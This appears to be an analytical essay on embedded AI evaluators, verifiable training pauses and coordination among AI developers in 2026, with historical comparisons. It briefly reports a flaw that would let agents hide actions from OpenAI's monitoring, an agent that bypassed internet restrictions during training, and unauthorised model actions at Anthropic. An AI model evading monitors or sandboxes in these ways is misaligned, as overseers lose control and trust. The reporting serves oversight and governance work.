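These terms followed a dispute. Two unnamed people told Reuters that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over evaluators' publications, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed. Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

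The summer pilot at OpenAI was the most restrictive of the three. OpenAI staff accompanied the two researchers on site, and the devices OpenAI issued them never left the premises. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI told the researchers that it had since fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published. A rival could therefore learn from independent researchers that OpenAI's monitoring had been faulty, but had to rely on OpenAI's own claim that it had improved.

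Under an unusual rule in its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. An attestation is still the company's own word, but OpenAI would find it harder to disown than an engineer's remark. If OpenAI could easily attest to something harmless, readers have some reason to take a refusal as bad news, as they would take a firm's silence when proof is easy to provide.

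OpenAI's other three agreements differ in scope, but the company says all the initial assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use.

- METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. (Reinforcement learning is a form of post-training that rewards a model for successful answers or actions.) Within that run, METR would set its own priorities. The two also plan another test of OpenAI's monitoring.
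- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will help monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work.
- Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for understanding AI systems, is the fourth assessor.

None of these agreements is mainly meant to confirm a pause. METR's work on the reinforcement learning run, for instance, could show what happened in that run but could not rule out others at OpenAI. Its broader access at Anthropic is better suited to checking a pause, since a large pretraining run would be hard to hide from six people who can read internal documents and talk to staff. If METR reported that no such run had started, rivals would no longer have to take Anthropic's word for it.

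### METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic

The most detailed public result so far comes from an earlier arrangement, which Sam McCandlish of Anthropic described as separate from the embedded-evaluator programme. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR's staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and interviewed the employees responsible. Anthropic gave them internal data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and computing power, along with benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for future ones, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of METR's report.

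METR concluded on 5 November that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR based this judgment on all the evidence and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

METR made a narrower estimate from benchmark scores. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into a single score, to compare how fast Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025. METR found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At 1.9 times the old rate, a year brings about as much progress as 23 months did before.

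The benchmark scores show how much faster the models improved, but not why. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought Anthropic's use of AI in its research probably explained most of the current acceleration. Part of the evidence came from Anthropic employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that those using the most capable internal model said, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive.

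This does not mean that Anthropic's models improve 12 times as fast. People may overestimate how much a tool helps them, and a project also includes work that the tool does not speed up. If AI made half of a project 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole project would go only about 1.8 times as fast.

METR also said it could have overestimated the acceleration if Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow, or if the index depends too heavily on tasks whose answers are easy to check. But some growth rates had risen again recently, so the estimate could already be too low. METR found no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress within 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

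Rivals learned about Anthropic's training as well. METR disclosed that Anthropic had three unreleased models, whose training had finished in July, in August to September, and in September to October. Outsiders normally get such information only when a company releases a model, if at all. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, and that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the rate of progress had hardly changed.

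The disclosure could help developers that want to slow down together by letting them respond to each other sooner. It could also encourage a rival to hurry, since it reveals that Anthropic is further ahead than its products suggest.

### A public conclusion with private grounds

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including its analysis of bottlenecks. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk. The agreement for this assessment let Anthropic redact any non-public information, but it also let METR disclose that there were redactions and whether the conclusions depended significantly on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the key evidence it could and could not discuss.

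Anthropic's reason for the redactions is that the details could help other developers go faster. This is a serious concern, because a method that doubles one company's rate of progress could do the same for its competitors. According to ETV Bharat, McCandlish argued that this would worsen the risks that worried METR. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, so outsiders cannot tell how much it removed for safety and how much for profit.

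When a company redacts a published report, an evaluator can help readers judge the redactions if it has read the missing text and can comment on it. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for example, METR read both the full and redacted versions of Anthropic's report and judged the redactions justified on balance. Readers still had to trust METR, but they didn't have to rely on Anthropic's word alone.

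After the November report, it was close to common knowledge that METR thought progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. METR's reasons were not even mutual knowledge among developers, because Anthropic's rivals had not seen the most important evidence. METR acknowledged that the public therefore had to rely on its judgment more than was ideal.

A conclusion published without the evidence behind it is less useful when that evidence is ambiguous. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff disagreed. Another competent team might have used the same data to estimate the acceleration at 1.3 times. A rival that already expected slow progress cannot tell whether the data would change its mind or whether METR just started with different expectations.

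Rivals may also have evidence that bears on Anthropic's evidence. For example, Google might have found that a training method stops working at larger scales, while Anthropic might be assuming in its forecasts that the method will keep working. Each company's estimate would be reasonable given its own evidence, but the combined evidence would support a different estimate. Even an evaluator that works at both companies may not be able to combine their evidence. Clubic reports that METR's embedded team at Anthropic is sealed off from the rest of METR, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

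For some purposes, readers need only an evaluator's conclusion. METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one understated the acceleration overall. Readers could therefore revise their estimates upwards without seeing the private version. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the assessment as her colleagues' work, compared their report with Anthropic's safety policy and thought the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Five days later, Anthropic declared that it had met its research-automation threshold, though the timing alone does not show that the report influenced the decision.

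METR's newer terms at Anthropic allow redactions only in predefined categories, which is an improvement if the categories are as narrow as the company claims. But Anthropic's examples of what it cannot share publicly include information about computing power and training. If its categories cover those subjects, a future report on what is driving the acceleration could have many of the same gaps.

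### Objections to embedded evaluation

Some critics think the teams are too small. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company. He says they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and would inevitably leave some unread. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, but Krell points out that those banks get whole teams of examiners, who follow procedures established over decades.

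His objection is strongest against a broad assurance that a company is safe, because a serious fault may be in something nobody read. It is weaker when an evaluator answers a narrow question, such as whether a large training run has started. Two people found important faults in OpenAI's monitoring in three weeks, and in March METR reported similar success at Anthropic with one person. Neither exercise could rule out other faults.

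**Dependence on the company** is a harder problem. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and an evaluator that needs access next year may hesitate to offend them now. Being paid by the company can add to the pressure. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture to assess it, while conceding that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

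METR is less exposed to this pressure. It is funded by donations, accepts no payment for its assessments, and announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. However, AI companies do give it access and free use of their models. In May, METR (2026) publicly criticised the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, finding that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small and poorly designed staff survey. Anthropic still gave METR more access later that year. But outsiders cannot know whether METR has softened other findings, and no law obliges Anthropic to keep inviting it back.

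Companies worry that evaluators will leak secrets to competitors. Two proposals are to have company employees observe evaluators at work and to stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both could reduce leaks, but employees may be less candid if a manager is watching, which is presumably one reason METR wants developers to allow private staff interviews. A ban on working at two companies at once would also use up the small supply of qualified evaluators faster and make it harder for anyone to compare companies by the same standard.

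Outside attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole a key for using public models and, in a second incident, probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. Keeping the most valuable secrets on company devices, as OpenAI did in its pilot, limits what an attacker could steal from an evaluator. Binding confidentiality agreements deter deliberate leaks.

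Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to have evaluators with employee-level access, but OpenAI's November agreements give assessors only what each assessment needs. This includes some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, such as source code, training data and saved versions of models. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and praises the choice of assessors, but concludes that the agreements do not fulfil Altman's promise. He also notes that OpenAI did not mention the promise and presented the agreements as meeting its obligations under the White House Accord, which requires only an outside auditor or evaluator.

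OpenAI can reply that this is only the first phase and that an assessor studying one training run does not need to see everything. Limited access is reasonable when both sides have agreed on what to assess, but it makes assessors less likely to find a problem that nobody asked them to look for, such as a second training run. To keep the original promise, OpenAI would have to let at least one team look around more freely.

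### Companies without embedded evaluators

All these arrangements are at Anthropic or OpenAI. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed the accord but do not appear to have announced embedded evaluators. Microsoft and the leading Chinese developers do not appear to have announced any either. If any of these companies has admitted evaluators privately, its rivals do not know about the findings and so cannot rely on them.

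Google and Meta have accepted a weaker form of outside assessment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which both companies, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR needed the companies' approval to disclose private information. A company could also withdraw without METR announcing it, so readers would not have known whether a company missing from the report had refused to take part or had left after seeing the results.

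The gap matters most to a developer that will pause only if all its serious competitors do. Suppose it is 95% sure that Anthropic and OpenAI have each paused, thanks to their evaluators, but only 70% sure that Google has, which has no evaluators. If the three decisions are independent, the developer should estimate a 63% chance that all three have paused. Even if it were certain about Anthropic and OpenAI, that chance would rise only to 70%, well below 7/8.

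## Announced pauses and staged releases, 2019 to 2026

AI developers were announcing staged releases by 2019, seven years before Anthropic and OpenAI let in embedded evaluators. In most cases since then, rivals have had to rely only on the developer's account and what they could observe themselves. Much has depended on whether the developer spoke before, during or after acting.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but held back the full version, because it feared people would use it to write fake news and spam or to impersonate others. It instead released a version about a twelfth of the size and promised to discuss its strategy again in six months. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

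Other researchers knew about the plan from the start and could download each version as it appeared, but they could not test whether the full model was as dangerous as OpenAI feared. Two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, built a model of the same size with about $50,000 of computing and published it in August, more than two months before OpenAI published its own. They had read OpenAI's reasons and disagreed about the risk, so more information about OpenAI's plans would probably not have changed their minds.

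A developer can also hold a model back without announcing it. Amodei later said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had delayed releasing its first Claude model by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe such a new technology was. Anthropic made no announcement at the time that rivals could respond to.

### The 2023 call for a "public and verifiable" pause

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it. The letter said the pause should be "public and verifiable" and include all the key developers, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the developers could not arrange this quickly.

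No leading developer announced that it would comply. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. That may have been all the letter asked of OpenAI, but he offered no evidence and set no date. In May Google announced that its next model, Gemini, was already in training. Elon Musk signed the letter the same month he incorporated a new AI company, xAI.

A developer could fairly have said that it could not check what the others were doing, since nobody had a working method of verifying a pause. It would also have struggled to apply the letter's limit to itself. OpenAI had kept GPT-4's size and training compute secret, so a rival could not easily tell whether its next run would produce a more powerful model. Nor could a developer count on the others to stop, because none had promised to. These were real obstacles, but no developer committed to pausing if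 they were removed.

### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, only to selected organisations. OpenAI began a phased release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Businesses got it first so that they could fix their own vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

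Rivals had almost four weeks' notice that OpenAI was worried about its model Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of its safety framework. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September and explained that only a small group of testers could at first use the model for advanced cybersecurity work, so the staged release limited what Astra would do for its users as well as who could use it.

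Customers could test what Astra refused to do, but outsiders could not fully check OpenAI's evidence that the model was safe enough to release. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A rival would need to see the requests to know how difficult the tests were.

Semafor describes the release as an echo of Anthropic's. OpenAI may have been following Anthropic's example, but its own framework required stronger safeguards for a model at the Critical level, so it might have restricted Astra anyway. A third developer could not claim not to know about either release, but it could still say that its own model was less dangerous, and nobody could test that without access to the model.

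### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

OpenAI's 7 August announcement also covered internal work. Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns* called it one of the first times a developer had publicly held back a model's development over security. Several more pauses became public later that year.

| | What stopped | What continued | When the public learned | Position in early December |
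|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, after the July attack on Hugging Face** | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, for two weeks | Not stated in full | 18 August, after the two weeks | Ended |
| **OpenAI, largest planned reinforcement learning run** | The whole run | Smaller training runs and tests | 18 August, during the pause | Restarted on 28 August |
| **OpenAI, Astra** | Internal work that did not meet new security rules | Work that met them | 7 August, as the pause began | Astra released; no full list of resumed work |
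| **OpenAI, after an incident on 20 September** | Training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Possibly pretraining | Within about a week | Resumed on 1 October, except for the model involved |
| **Anthropic, summer** | External cyber tests and some high-risk training environments | Other training | 31 August | Most training resumed |
| **Anthropic, next model** | Pretraining | Smaller-scale research | Widely on 30 November, through Amodei's essay, though the October stock market filing had already mentioned a delay | Paused until at least January |

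Much of OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, described steps the company had already taken. Immediately after the July attack, it had stopped running frontier models in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then let each kind of work resume once that work was secure enough. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning was also over, so rivals could no longer join it. The largest run was still on hold, but rivals had only ten days to respond before OpenAI restarted it. OpenAI disclosed the restart on 1 September, when it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

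The September pause left rivals with out-of-date information for longer. An agent in a training run had bypassed restrictions meant to keep it off the live internet and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused other work until it had confirmed the fix and done more security testing, according to *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions*. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company did not announce this until 23 October.

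For those 22 days, anyone relying on OpenAI's last announcement would have thought it was still paused. A rival that had stopped because OpenAI had stopped would have been pausing alone for twice as long as OpenAI's own pause. Pausing alone is the worst outcome for a developer in the assurance game. OpenAI had announced conditions for resuming, not a date, and outsiders could not see when it had met them.

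The wording also left unclear whether pretraining had stopped. OpenAI paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. If "with tool-use" applies to the whole list, pretraining could have continued, because models normally don't use tools at that stage. The later statement that reinforcement learning and internal use had resumed, with no mention of pretraining, fits this reading but does not prove it.

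Outsiders could check some of what OpenAI did during the pause. Its tests uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and Brotli's maintainers published a record of the flaw and released updated versions. This supports OpenAI's claim that it was testing its defences, but a company can do that while it trains models.

OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra after concluding that the model did not meet its safety requirements, according to Israel National News. OpenAI does not appear to have released it since. Rivals can see that the model has not been released, but they cannot verify the reason. The decision also does not rule out internal use, which could help OpenAI with research on its next model.

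On 31 August, Anthropic described its own partial pauses in a post called *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The pauses followed several incidents in which its models had acted without authorisation. *Axios* (2026), a summary of the American outlet's coverage by the Azerbaijani news agency Report, says that most of the training later resumed with better monitoring and isolation. Neither company had embedded evaluators at the time who could have confirmed its pause. Rivals therefore knew about the pauses by September but could still say they could not check them.

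### Did anyone follow?

Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood that August to a caution flag in motor racing, which requires every driver to slow down and forbids overtaking. Siegler conceded that the comparison was imperfect because AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down. A caution flag is also common knowledge among the drivers, and officials punish anyone who ignores it.

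OpenAI did not make its August pause depend on what its rivals did. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that Altman called for industry-wide safety standards and said OpenAI would continue its own safety work in the meantime. PYMNTS's headline, *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, presented Meta as speeding up. Anthropic disclosed its partial pauses 13 days after OpenAI's post, but they had already lasted several weeks by then, so the post cannot have caused them.

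Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Anthropic's pretraining delay within hours of Amodei's essay on 30 November, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). They proposed flexible limits on how much more intelligent than humans an AI system could become. A company would have to show that it could handle the risks of one level before moving to the next. The proposal might restrain OpenAI later, but it did not commit the company to delaying a training run by six weeks.

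Anthropic did not wait for one. It had already moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Amodei also warned that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on security by January. Moving staff is a bigger sacrifice for a company than making an announcement, so it makes the pause more believable, though outsiders still depend largely on Anthropic for the figures.

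### Building shared awareness

The July 2026 employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research, but it did not ask anyone to stop. Besides Amodei, The Decoder names OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, among the signatories.

The letter may have created common knowledge, as the father's announcement did for the muddy children. Before it, a researcher at Meta might have known that people at OpenAI were worried without being sure that those people knew of the worry at Meta. Once more than 1,200 names were on one public list, each signatory could see who else had signed and expect them to have seen the list too. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, thought the letter's main value was building shared awareness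 of the need for coordination.

The signatories agreed on little beyond the text, however. Danny Sawyer of Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he prefers having a plan to panicking in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take. Schulman would like the companies to design them voluntarily before the government steps in. A signature therefore does not show that someone would support a joint pause, and most signatories do not decide when their companies train models.

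Chief executives usually have far more say. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed embedded evaluators, then coordination between companies in democratic countries, and eventually coordination with other governments. Holland & Knight explains that the companies might agree on checkpoints. For example, if a model could exploit software flaws on its own at a certain success rate, it would have to pass set alignment tests before its developer could continue. Companies might also limit the computing power used for training, or how far they used AI to improve AI.

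Altman and Musk replied the same day. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Their replies made it close to common knowledge that the heads of three leading developers had endorsed pacing, but neither reply included a promise to slow down. By Aumann's argument, a developer that planned to keep racing would have had the same reason to endorse pacing as one that planned to slow down.

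Some of the companies' actions are better evidence. Outsiders could later compare Altman's promise about evaluators with the access OpenAI gave the evaluators. OpenAI also asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, according to UA.News' Chinese edition. A company with no interest in slowing down would have had less reason to ask.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disagreed on 15 September. According to ETV Bharat, he implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a Muse model over safety and security concerns. His dissent is harder to dismiss as insincere than the endorsements are, because a company that secretly wanted its rivals to slow down would have done better to agree with Amodei. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also disagreed, but Nvidia sells the chips that developers use to train models and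 would lose orders if they trained fewer.

Zuckerberg's position gives other developers a reason to keep going that better communication cannot remove. A developer that will pause only if every serious competitor pauses now knows that Meta has made no such commitment, and knows that everyone else knows it. Meta's own reason is that it disagrees that a joint slowdown is needed, which does not depend on what it knows about its rivals' plans.

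### Four versions of coordinated pausing

Amodei's checkpoints resemble a scheme that Alaga and Schuett, two researchers at GovAI, proposed in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). In their scheme, a pause begins when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. They noted that the calls for a moratorium that year were not tied to such tests.

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
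2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it and similar models, and stops publishing related research.
3. Other developers hear about the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer or an auditor investigates the model, and the developer adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the model has met a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one that started the pause.

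Developers would also restrict access to similar models they had already released. Alaga and Schuett don't specify how dangerous a model must be to fail or what makes another model "similar". Each company would want to answer both questions in its own favour.

The scheme has four versions, which differ mainly in who passes on the news and who has authority over the pause.

| Version | Who tells the other developers | Who monitors the pause | Who decides when it ends |
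|---|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary pausing** | The developer, by publishing its results | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and the public | Each developer for itself |
| **Pausing agreement** | The developer whose model failed | The other developers, with penalties under a contract | The developers together |
| **Mutual auditor** | An auditor that all the developers use | The auditor | The auditor |
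| **Required pausing** | A regulator | The regulator | The regulator |

The events of August 2026 come closest to voluntary pausing. OpenAI tested Astra, found a possible danger, told the public and paused some of its work. No other developer is known to have paused a similar model in response, so the coordinated part of the scheme did not happen. Alaga and Schuett thought any other version of the scheme would be strictly better than voluntary pausing, because nobody can enforce a voluntary pause and a single developer that refuses to take part could do severe harm.

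A pausing agreement would be legally binding, but a developer could still pay the penalty and keep training. Antitrust law is also an obstacle. Alaga and Schuett suggest that each developer could instead make a separate agreement with an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which would pass on news of a failed test. They expect this to avoid the antitrust problem but concede that they are not antitrust experts.

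They find the mutual auditor especially promising. It would apply the same tests to every developer and tell them all about a failure at once, so they could no longer claim not to know about it and could seldom claim to be unable to check. METR is a little like such an auditor, since it assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI. But it has no known power to order a pause at either company or to tell one about a failed test at the other, and it has no embedded evaluators at the remaining developers. Developers may hesitate to give any single organisation that much authority.

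Amodei's November 2026 proposals are closer to mandatory pauses, because they would let a regulator stop the release of a dangerous model. In both September and November he argued that voluntary steps would not be enough. For now, though, the White House Accord leaves release decisions to the companies.

### The nuclear test moratorium

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons from November 1958 to September 1961 without a treaty, mainly through public announcements. The Soviet Union declared in March 1958 that it would stop, just after finishing a series of tests. The Americans and the British completed tests of their own before stopping. In August President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union did the same, and Britain made a similar offer.

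Each side could check part of what the other did. Experts from both sides had concluded in Geneva that summer that a network of about 170 land stations, supported by ships, could detect most explosions above 5 kilotons. The Soviet Union, which had resumed testing in the autumn, set off two more bombs in the first days of November. American instruments detected them, and Eisenhower said publicly that the United States was no longer bound by its offer but would continue to refrain from testing for the time being. The pause survived this publicly known breach because the United States preferred to continue it.

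Small underground explosions were harder to detect. During the moratorium, American scientists at Los Alamos also carried out dozens of tiny experiments that released a little nuclear energy. Their government did not count these as weapons tests, and Los Alamos did not publish an account of them until 1987. OpenAI and Anthropic likewise continued smaller-scale work during their pauses, but they disclosed it much sooner.

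The moratorium ended openly. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume, and it exploded a bomb two days later. The United States resumed underground testing within two weeks. Neither side spent weeks wrongly believing that the other was still paused, as OpenAI's rivals may have in October 2026. But the Soviet series included dozens of tests, among them the largest nuclear explosion ever, and must have taken months to prepare. The Americans could detect explosions much better than preparations for them. A lab that paused pretraining could also prepare in secret, for example by collecting data, building data centres or improving algorithms.

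A nuclear explosion shakes the ground, and one in the open air spreads radioactive debris across borders. An AI training run produces no comparable signal. The nuclear test moratorium also involved only three governments, none of which had to worry about shareholders or antitrust law. France, which had not joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The pause continued, perhaps because France was so far behind. A developer outside an AI pause might be much closer to the leaders. The treaty that the three governments signed in 1963 banned tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where the two sides could not agree on inspections. A similar AI agreement might restrict large training runs and leave out internal use, which is harder to check.

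### Influence or coincidence?

Two companies that pause at about the same time may be responding to each other, to the same event or to separate problems. After the Hugging Face attack, all developers had reason to inspect their security. If two companies each had an independent 50% chance of finding something that made them pause, both would pause one time in four, even if neither was responding to the other. The partial pauses of summer 2026 therefore do not show that one company's disclosure led another to pause.

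Money may also explain some of the restraint. According to UA.News' Chinese edition, Semafor's Reed Albergotti argues that slowing down would suit the companies because each new generation of models costs far more than the last. A developer might therefore delay a model for safety, profit or both, and would have reason to mention only safety.

The record also leaves out pauses that nobody announced. Anthropic held back its first Claude without announcing it, and developers may have done the same with many other models, or considered pausing and decided against it. A handful of public cases cannot show how often rivals match a pause, or how often they would if they could verify it.

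Outsiders could more easily judge a rival's influence on a company if the company stated in advance what it would do when that rival paused. Suppose a developer promised to postpone its next training run if Anthropic's delay lasted beyond January and METR confirmed it. If both conditions were met and the developer postponed its run, outsiders would have good evidence that Anthropic had influenced it. If the developer went ahead anyway, it could no longer blame a lack of information. Antitrust lawyers might advise against such a promise, but a regulator could ask each developer for one in confidence.
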